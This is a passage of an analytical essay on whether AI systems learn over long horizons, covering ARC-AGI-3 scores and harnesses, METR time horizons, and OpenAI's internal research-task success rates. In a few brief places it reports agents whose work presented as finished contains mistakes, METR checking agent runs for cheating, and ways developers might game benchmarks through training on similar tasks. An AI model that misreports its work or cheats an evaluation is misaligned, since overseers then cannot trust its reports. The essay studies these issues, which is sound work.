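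The guarantee is only relative to the options on the list. Suppose a program uses one of 10 fixed rules to send each invoice to a department, and the best rule is wrong 40% of the time. Over 1,000 invoices, the method's expected number of errors is at most about 434, compared with 400 for the best rule, so its regret is low. But it will keep being wrong about 40% of the time, however long it runs. A clerk who notices what the misdirected invoices have in common might devise an eleventh rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Much of what people learn in a new job is like this eleventh rule, and a system can have low regret relative to the original ten without finding it.

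### One ability or several

To get there, the clerk had to look into the errors, give up her earlier idea of how the routing worked, remember enough cases to see a pattern, and judge whether the new rule was really better. All of these abilities contribute to the slope, so the slope alone does not show which of them a slow learner lacks.

A model can have trouble revising a belief even when it doesn't need to remember anything from an earlier session. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the reasoning that its 2025 model K2 Thinking produced while trying to identify a film character from a list of clues about the actor. The model quickly found an actor who fit many clues but had not starred in an alien-invasion film, which ruled him out. It kept returning to him and rechecking his films, with the same result, and his first name appears 71 times in the reasoning. It eventually found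 the right answer. Some rechecking is sensible when searches aren't fully reliable, but this much looks like trouble with revising a belief. Better notes for the next day would not have fixed it, because the trouble arose within a single session.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* wrote that weak fluid intelligence is a much bigger handicap if a system can never remember its solutions, because it has to solve the same problem from scratch every time. The commenter expected that letting the system learn during use would save a lot of effort but do less to widen the range of problems it could solve at all. The same commenter thought that models also lack metacognitive skills, meaning skills for monitoring and directing one's own thinking, and that these overlap only partly with fluid intelligence. Another commenter described exploration as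 a complement to sample-efficient learning.

Psychologists would check whether learners who explore well also tend to revise, remember and judge well. Such correlations would make a single underlying ability more plausible. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* applied this approach to the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found that the capabilities were related. For long-horizon learning, a researcher would need to correlate rates of improvement rather than scores. Even then, a correlation could be misleading, because developers who spend more on a model tend to improve all its abilities at once. The abilities may therefore rise together without depending on one another, like those of Hebb's healthy children.

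An experiment that changes one component at a time would be more informative. In a crude model, a system benefits from a lesson only if it looks in the right place, draws the right conclusion, retains it and can tell whether the resulting work is good. A forgetful system might succeed at retention 10% of the time and at each of the other steps 90% of the time. It would benefit from 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 7%, of the lessons available. A mediocre system that succeeded at each of the four steps 52% of the time would also benefit from about 7%. If both had perfect notes, the forgetful system would benefit from 73% of the lessons and the mediocre one from only 14%.

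Testers could run the same experiment on the other components by supplying a reliable reviewer in place of the system's own judgment, or by suggesting which experiments to run. If one such aid brings AI systems close to human rates of improvement, the gap is mostly due to one missing part. If each aid helps a little and only all of them together help a lot, the weakness is more general. For AI systems, it seems safer to start by assuming several abilities rather than one, because developers can add a memory to the harness without changing how the model reasons.

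A system that learns one job quickly may not learn others quickly. A tester could rank a group of systems by how quickly they improve at billing software, warehouse scheduling, and running a small laboratory, with starting skill matched each time. A stable ranking would be evidence of a general ability. If the ranking changed from job to job, a single score for long-horizon fluid intelligence would be an average, and the choice of jobs would largely determine which system scored highest.

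## Tests of quick adaptation to unfamiliar games

Measuring improvement over months takes months, and learners with equal skill and background are hard to find. Both problems are smaller when a test lasts only a few minutes. A tester can give a person and an AI system a game that neither has seen, explain nothing, and count the moves each needs to win. The best-known test of this kind comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop. The leading AI models failed it almost completely in March 2026, but by September one of them had a nearly perfect score.

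### From puzzles to games

Chollet released the first test in the series, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 alongside his formula for intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles helps little. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. For years, language models that answered without first reasoning did poorly. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5%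 on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

Training on similar puzzles probably explains some of that progress. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the test. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, check the solutions with a program, train on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with both tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

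In both tests the solver also receives all the evidence at the start, whereas a new employee or a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to find it.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise explain only how to submit a move. The player has to discover what each action does, which objects matter and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

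In one game, ls20, the player moves around a map, changes a symbol in various ways until it matches an object, and then brings it to that object. A newcomer sees only colored blocks. She might press each key to find out which block she controls, notice that the symbol changes when she crosses a certain spot, and only then suspect that the symbol is supposed to match the object.

The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so players could rely only on very basic knowledge of objects, shapes, simple physics and purposeful behavior. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, and a million random moves should not be enough to win them.

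The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the rest private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls the semi-private set, and takes its official scores from this set. To run these tests, it has to send the games to the companies that run the models, which have agreed not to retain the data.

### How people did

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting for puzzle-solving ability, and recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A session lasted 90 minutes and covered about nine games, and a successful attempt typically took about eight minutes. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Around ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it.

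The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which people finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All 10 people who played the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

The human baseline for each level was originally the second-lowest number of actions that first-time players needed to complete it. This depended too much on luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route. The foundation switched to the median number of actions among players who completed the level, using the higher of the two middle values when the number of players is even. This change and a higher cap on each level's score together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

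### The action-efficiency score

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a actions, the system's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. ARC Prize works through three cases in its documentation: a system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring, the last two would score 50% and 10%. The foundation squares the ratio because it wants a clear difference between systems that play about as efficiently as people and systems that waste many moves. In official tests the 100-action case would actually score zero, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

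Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a system that matches the human baseline on the first four and fails the fifth gets 10/15, or about 67%. The overall score is the average across games.

The LessWrong user momom2 criticized the scoring in *momom2's Shortform*, calling the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing an analysis to get the desired result. momom2 argued that the rules guarantee a high human score, penalize anything below it and hide anything above it, and estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. OpenAI later put the average tester's score at 48%.

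This criticism of the headline is fair, because players who never finished a level don't affect its baseline. A model that scores 48% is therefore about as good as an average tester, not half as good. But the squaring did not create the gap between humans and AI models. Before July 2026, no model had finished more than one of the 25 public games under the official rules, and a more lenient formula could not have turned unfinished levels into a high score.

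A subtler problem is that the score counts the actions players spend finding out how the game works together with those they spend carrying out a plan. Suppose a person and a model each need 15 actions to work out the rules. The person then takes 25 more to reach the goal, while the model calculates a perfect route of 10. The model has used 25 actions against the person's 40, although both learned equally fast. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent, SARBLOH, that may have benefited in this way. On the levels it cleared, it typically used 77% as many actions as people, in part because it wrote search programs and committed to whole paths at once.

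### How the early models failed

The highest score on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next releases scored lower, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models' games to identify what went wrong.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but could not work out how the whole game fit together. In one game, the player has to turn a container the right way and then dip it in paint to copy a picture. Opus had seen both actions by its sixth move but never combined them into a plan. In other cases, accumulated skill was a handicap because the models mistook a new game for a famous one. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted moves testing that idea.

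A model could also win a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered, because its early success had strengthened the wrong idea.

Opus tended to settle on a theory too early, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but failed to commit to it. In a game about reflections, for example, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

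### Learning a game and keeping what one has learned

Some of this confusion came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as many tokens. GPT-5.5's habit of reopening ideas it had already reached may have had the same cause.

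The foundation had resisted special harnesses with good reason. A team at Duke University had built one with a few public games in mind, and with it Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The gain evidently came partly from the designers' knowledge. In response to OpenAI's result, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the test but accepted general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

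When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation therefore tested it in two ways. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores and costs for the semi-private games, at several settings for how much the model reasons:

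| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra had the same weights and played the same games in both harnesses. In the Standard harness, it forgot everything after each move and had only a record of the game and a note it had written to itself. Its near-perfect scores in the other harness show that it could work out how the games functioned, so most of its shortfall in the Standard harness came from failing to retain what it was able to understand.

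Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes on positions, rules and planned moves, and the foundation's staff thought it more precise than other models' notes. But Astra scored at least 35 percentage points lower at every setting when it relied on these notes. That is a bad sign for using notes to carry over a month's experience at work, since these games take a person only minutes. However, the Provider Adapter also replaces old material with summaries, and Astra did very well with those. How much of its reasoning a system keeps between compressions may matter more than whether it compresses its experience.

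Preserving its reasoning did not make GPT-5.6 Sol a strong player, as it still reached only 38.3%. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. So Astra, the newer model, was also much better at working out games, or at writing down what it had worked out. Neither harness changed any weights or carried lessons from one game to the next.

### Fewer moves than people

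The official record rose quickly over 2026:

| Release | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Before April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% Standard, 99.9% Provider Adapter |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Other companies' models have since caught up. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It doesn't specify which harness was used for each, but these scores are probably comparable to Astra's higher figure. Smaller models still do badly, including some that did well on the older tests. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

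Astra also needed less experience than people did. At its maximum reasoning effort, with its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) had reported a "clear divide" between people and AI in action efficiency, and before the launch the foundation predicted that the divide would last even when AI systems could finish the games. That prediction was consistent with the evidence at the time. The winner of the foundation's 2025 preview contest, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen, took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels.

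The foundation now acknowledges that its prediction holds only for brute-force systems like that one. According to ARC Prize, leading models almost always either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as a person. This is a serious counterexample to the view that AI systems always need far more experience than people. It is somewhat weaker than it looks from the 96% figure, because exact planning also saves actions and the testers earned bonuses for finishing games but not for saving moves.

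The comparison also leaves out thinking, so a model can reason between moves for any length of time without lowering its score. That suits a measure of learning per unit of experience, but an employer would care about the cost. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while a human attempt cost the foundation about $13, plus $5 if it succeeded. Most of the human fee paid for the person's time. The electricity needed to power a brain for one attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

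### Familiarity and eyesight

A model can score well on unseen games partly because it has practiced on similar ones. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both came out a year or more after the first ARC-AGI-3 games, so their developers could have trained them on imitations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a partial check using Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 also improved on its predecessor on Witness, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a puzzle that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on the genre. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback and that the older model also beat Opus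 5 on some ARC games.

Keeping the test games private makes memorized solutions unlikely but does not rule out this kind of preparation. Results on the public games are even weaker evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on them for coding agents, but cautions that the models may have seen those games in training.

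A second doubt is that the early scores may have understated the models' ability to learn. A model receives thousands of numbers in place of the picture that a person takes in at a glance. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as short lines of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, beat all five in about as many steps as people took. Their harness also preserved the model's reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, the model could evidently discover rules of this kind under better conditions.

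Battleday and colleagues built 70 text games with hidden rules and goals to study discovery without pictures. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, though many of the players were keen puzzle solvers and some took more than an hour. Opus 5 won 50 of the 70. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but won 69 when told the rules, so nearly all of its difficulty was in finding them. An agent built on Opus 5 had reached 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the 20 hardest text games it did no better than Opus 5 with a minimal harness. These results suggest that success on ARC-AGI-3 may not carry over fully to harder discoveries, but they don't cover the newest models, because the last run was in August 2026, before Astra's release.

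If familiarity with the genre accounts for part of Astra's score, Astra would resemble the trained explorer discussed earlier. By Chollet's definition, that explorer's habits count toward intelligence only if they work on tasks the developers did not foresee. The developers did not foresee the particular rules and goals of the private games, but they did foresee the general format of a small colored grid with a few controls.

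### From minutes to months

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of artificial general intelligence, noting that the games have a narrow format, predictable mechanics and fixed goals, unlike the open-ended real world. Within those limits, the result is hard to dispute. The strongest models can now learn how a small, unfamiliar, deterministic world works by acting in it, with no more experience than an ordinary person needs.

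It is easier to learn from one's actions in these games than in a job. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful experiment can settle a question. The player also sees the effect at once and knows when she has completed a level. In a job, an agent that broke the billing software's rounding rule might not find out until it had made many other changes, any of which might look like the cause.

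ARC-AGI-3 requires some cumulative learning, because later levels of a game depend on earlier ones. But that accumulation ends with the game, and the score doesn't measure whether a player improves from the first game to the fifty-fifth. *Continual-ARC* (2026) addresses part of this gap by presenting ARC puzzles in a long sequence, so that a system can benefit from what it worked out earlier.

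## Tests by length of task

ARC-AGI-3 games take a person minutes, whereas a single task in a job can take hours or days. A longer task gives more chances to learn from failed attempts. The best-known tests of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and AI agents have completed longer and longer tasks in them. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents are learning more during a task, because a person may spend much of a long task learning things that the model already learned in training.

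### RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at machine learning research. Its seven tasks are open-ended. One is to make code run as fast as possible on a graphics chip, and another is to predict from small experiments how best to train a larger model. Each task has a scoring rule, so participants can keep improving their solutions until time runs out. The experts worked in eight-hour sessions.

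*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of AI agents and human experts from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours.

It is tempting to credit the experts' steeper curve to learning. By the afternoon, an expert has watched several ideas fail and has a better sense of what to try next, while an agent may still be producing variations on its first attempt. That probably happened to some extent, but a slow start would also make the curve steep. Suppose an expert spends the first hour and 46 minutes reading the code and setting up, and then gains 1 point an hour. An agent starts at once and gains 0.47 points an hour. After two hours the agent has four times as many points as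 the expert, and after 32 hours it has half as many, although both worked at a constant speed and neither learned anything that made them faster. (The real curves were more complicated. This example puts the expert well ahead by the eighth hour, when the actual lead was narrow.)

For the 32-hour comparison, METR also took the best result from several shorter attempts that totaled 32 hours. Picking the best of four attempts helps most when the attempts differ a lot, as they would if four experts had four different ideas. Part of the experts' lead may therefore come from the variety among them. None of it can come from a person learning over 32 hours, because nobody worked on one task for that long.

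### How METR measures a time horizon

METR later put the RE-Bench tasks into a larger collection and used it to compare AI models on a single scale, the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes half the time.

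METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates this number. METR first pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. When it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and reviewers check whether it cheated in any of them.

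Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It has the form

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

where t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR can read other horizons off the same curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

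Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR can locate a model's limit only if the model fails enough tasks in the collection, and Opus 4.6 succeeded at some of the hardest ones.

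The data on long tasks was limited in other ways too. In early 2026, METR revised the test and expanded it from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

### Long tasks without learning

METR describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily work for eight hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents look up fewer things, and they can often write in one go a program that a person would build in stages.

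Suppose a contractor spends five hours learning an old file format and a software library, then three hours writing and testing a converter for the format. A model that already knows the format and the library may finish in half an hour, having learned almost nothing. It still gets credit for an eight-hour task, because the task's length includes the time the contractor spent learning. For the same reason, a developer can lengthen a model's horizon by giving it more skill beforehand. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from 2025, suggested that a company could do this by collecting and training on prompts about cybersecurity and the training of AI models, two subjects that METR's tasks cover. The critique also pointed out that only 14 tasks then fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could change the result considerably.

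Some projects that take people months may require little new learning from a model. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a giant game to a new platform. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. C has a published standard, many existing compilers to check against, and decades of textbooks on writing compilers. An agent building a C compiler can therefore work for a very long time using skills it already has and frequent tests.

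Long tasks require some short-run adaptation. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that can't use its own results will probably fail at this. But an agent may also fail because it lacks the right knowledge or makes a careless mistake, and the final score doesn't distinguish these causes. Each of the six runs starts fresh, so METR's test cannot show whether an agent would do better on a second attempt.

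### What knowing a codebase is worth

The people METR times are also new to the work. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and acknowledges that someone who knew the project would usually be faster. Kwa and colleagues found that on a few repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

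That ratio shows roughly how much time accumulated context saves. If an agent has a horizon of ten hours, measured by how long contractors take, it completes half of the tasks that would take a maintainer between about 33 minutes and two hours. The shorter times are more relevant to an employer comparing the agent with her own experienced staff, while the ten-hour figure is more relevant if she is choosing between the agent and a freelancer.

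Both groups were skilled, so much of the difference between maintainers and contractors probably reflects what the maintainers had learned from months of working on that particular code. Some of it may arise because the maintainers are better programmers or designed the part of the program that broke. The comparison is some of the most direct evidence in METR's work that long-horizon learning is valuable to people. It does not show how much an agent would gain from the same months, because METR did not give an agent that experience.

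### Does success fall faster for AI systems?

Agents might also differ from people in how quickly their success declines as tasks get longer. If an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, its chance of success halves every time the task grows by another horizon length. A person who learns during the task might face a falling risk instead, because she makes fewer mistakes as she gets to know the problem and corrects some of her earlier ones.

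Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, which found that METR's early data on AI models fit the constant-risk pattern. Ord also noticed that people's success seemed to fall more slowly than this as tasks got longer, and suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes. If the difference were real and lasting, it would be evidence that agents learn less than people do within a single task.

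Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit the constant-risk pattern well. Constant risk makes the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth as long. The model's two reported horizons imply a β of about 0.58 in METR's formula, which gives these chances of success:

| Length of task | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 99.5% |
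| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

The curve suggests that Opus 4.5 failed surprisingly often at short tasks and succeeded surprisingly often at long ones. This could mean that it recovered from mistakes as people do. A simpler possibility is that it could do only some kinds of task, as was apparently true of GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips explained most failures, nearly all these tasks would have had mixed results. The share of impossible tasks may rise only gradually with length, which would produce a gentle curve even if the agent never learned from a mistake.

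The human data are too weak to settle whether the gap has closed. METR left people's failed attempts out of its task lengths and timed people on very few of the longest tasks. A proper comparison of the two curves would need many people to attempt the same multi-day tasks as the agents, with every failure counted.

### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks need clear instructions and automatic scoring so that the comparison is fair and repeatable, but many jobs provide neither. Lee notes that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the work was any good. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Witkin points out that METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, that few require careful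 use of a limited resource, and that few penalize mistakes severely. He also considers the human sample far too small and too closely connected to METR.

METR acknowledged most of the differences between its tasks and real work, and measured some of their effects. Agents did worse on messier tasks. Code can pass every test and still be hard for a colleague to maintain, and agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when a program checked it.

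Witkin's objections weaken the case for using time horizons to predict when agents will be able to do whole jobs. They matter less for comparisons between models, since every model faced the same tasks. For example, a biased human sample could make every horizon twice as long as it should be without changing the doubling time.

### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published a broader set of results for public models, covering skills that could speed up AI research. The update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article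 in MIT Technology Review.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news outlet The Information, reports that the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. In March 2025, METR estimated that the length had doubled every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, it revised the doubling time to 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, falls between these two estimates.

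Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The philosophy task is easier to interpret than the test-design task. The models apparently had no series of results to learn from, so their lower scores suggest weaker judgment rather than slower learning. Designing a useful test could require local knowledge as well as judgment. A researcher who has worked at METR for a year knows which tests her colleagues already have, which ones were misleading, and what they are worried about now. A talented outsider might propose a test they abandoned months ago. To separate judgment from local knowledge, METR staff could score designs by outsiders, new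 employees, and the models without knowing who produced each one.

Training may account for part of the weakness. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. For example, a researcher may not find out for a year whether she chose a good research direction. People still get better at choosing despite the slow feedback, perhaps by learning more from each result, by drawing on the judgment of experienced colleagues, or both.

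### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its own researchers without human help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In earlier data, covering January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

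Success varied even more by type of work than by length. The following rates combine figures from OpenAI with others that appear in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Type of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
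| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The low figure for code is surprising because programming is among the things these models do best. One explanation is that this code is private, large and full of decisions that only its maintainers remember, like the rounding rule in the billing software. If so, the agents lack something that people learn on the job. But the code also has to be extremely fast and reliable, which makes it hard to work on even for someone who knows it well. OpenAI could test whether missing knowledge explains the low figure by comparing an agent that has the notes and corrections from its last 50 tasks in the same code with one that starts without them.

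The improvement since March is not evidence of learning on the job either. OpenAI released stronger models during those months, so the October agents were better trained than the March ones. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to pick tasks that agents do well, some of the improvement came from the researchers' own learning, and the figures overstate the agents' progress. The figures understate it if researchers delegated harder tasks as the agents improved.

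OpenAI's staff think agents' judgment is still a weakness. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments and produce reliable results, and that work they present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct. According to the Russian report, researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but pretraining specialists had developed some of the ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought they were still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

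These answers don't show why the researchers have better judgment. They may have learned which ideas are promising from years of seeing experiments fail. They may also know more about the company's plans than the agent has been told.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark

OpenAI's agents succeed a little less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's newest time horizons are about a work week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses this kind of gap to argue that METR's benchmark badly exaggerates what AI systems can do in real work, and that the exaggeration is growing.

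Naam focuses on the 80% horizon, which he estimates from company data at about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Naam then uses current models' scores on a general index of AI capability to estimate their results on METR's test. These estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure for real tasks and 41 times Google's. He does not make this comparison for Anthropic, which has released less data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

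Much of this gap may come from measuring human time differently. METR measures how long a skilled newcomer takes, while the companies' estimates presumably refer to their own researchers, who already know the work. Naam accepts that an expert in a field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, which could easily come from messier instructions and stricter standards. A tenfold correction may be too large, but METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers makes it plausible. If it is about right, most of the gap comes from knowledge that employees have accumulated and a newly started agent lacks.

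Ratios between horizons can also exaggerate differences in success. When the success rate falls slowly with task length, a small change in the rate greatly changes the task length at which it is 80%. If success falls as slowly as it does for Opus 4.5, a 33-fold difference in horizon corresponds to succeeding at 80% rather than 97% of 16-minute tasks. At the length where OpenAI's agents succeed 46% of the time, it corresponds to 46% rather than 87%, which is still a serious shortfall.

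Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than the benchmark's also depends on the success rate chosen. He finds slow growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October, but the horizon grew faster at lower success rates. Agents had a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so their horizon at these success rates more than doubled in seven months. One can estimate the doubling time by working out how much longer a task would have to be to cancel the improvement. For two-to-four-hour tasks, this gives three to five months, depending on whether one uses the March or the October figures to judge how quickly success falls with length. METR's figure of 3.6 months is within that range.

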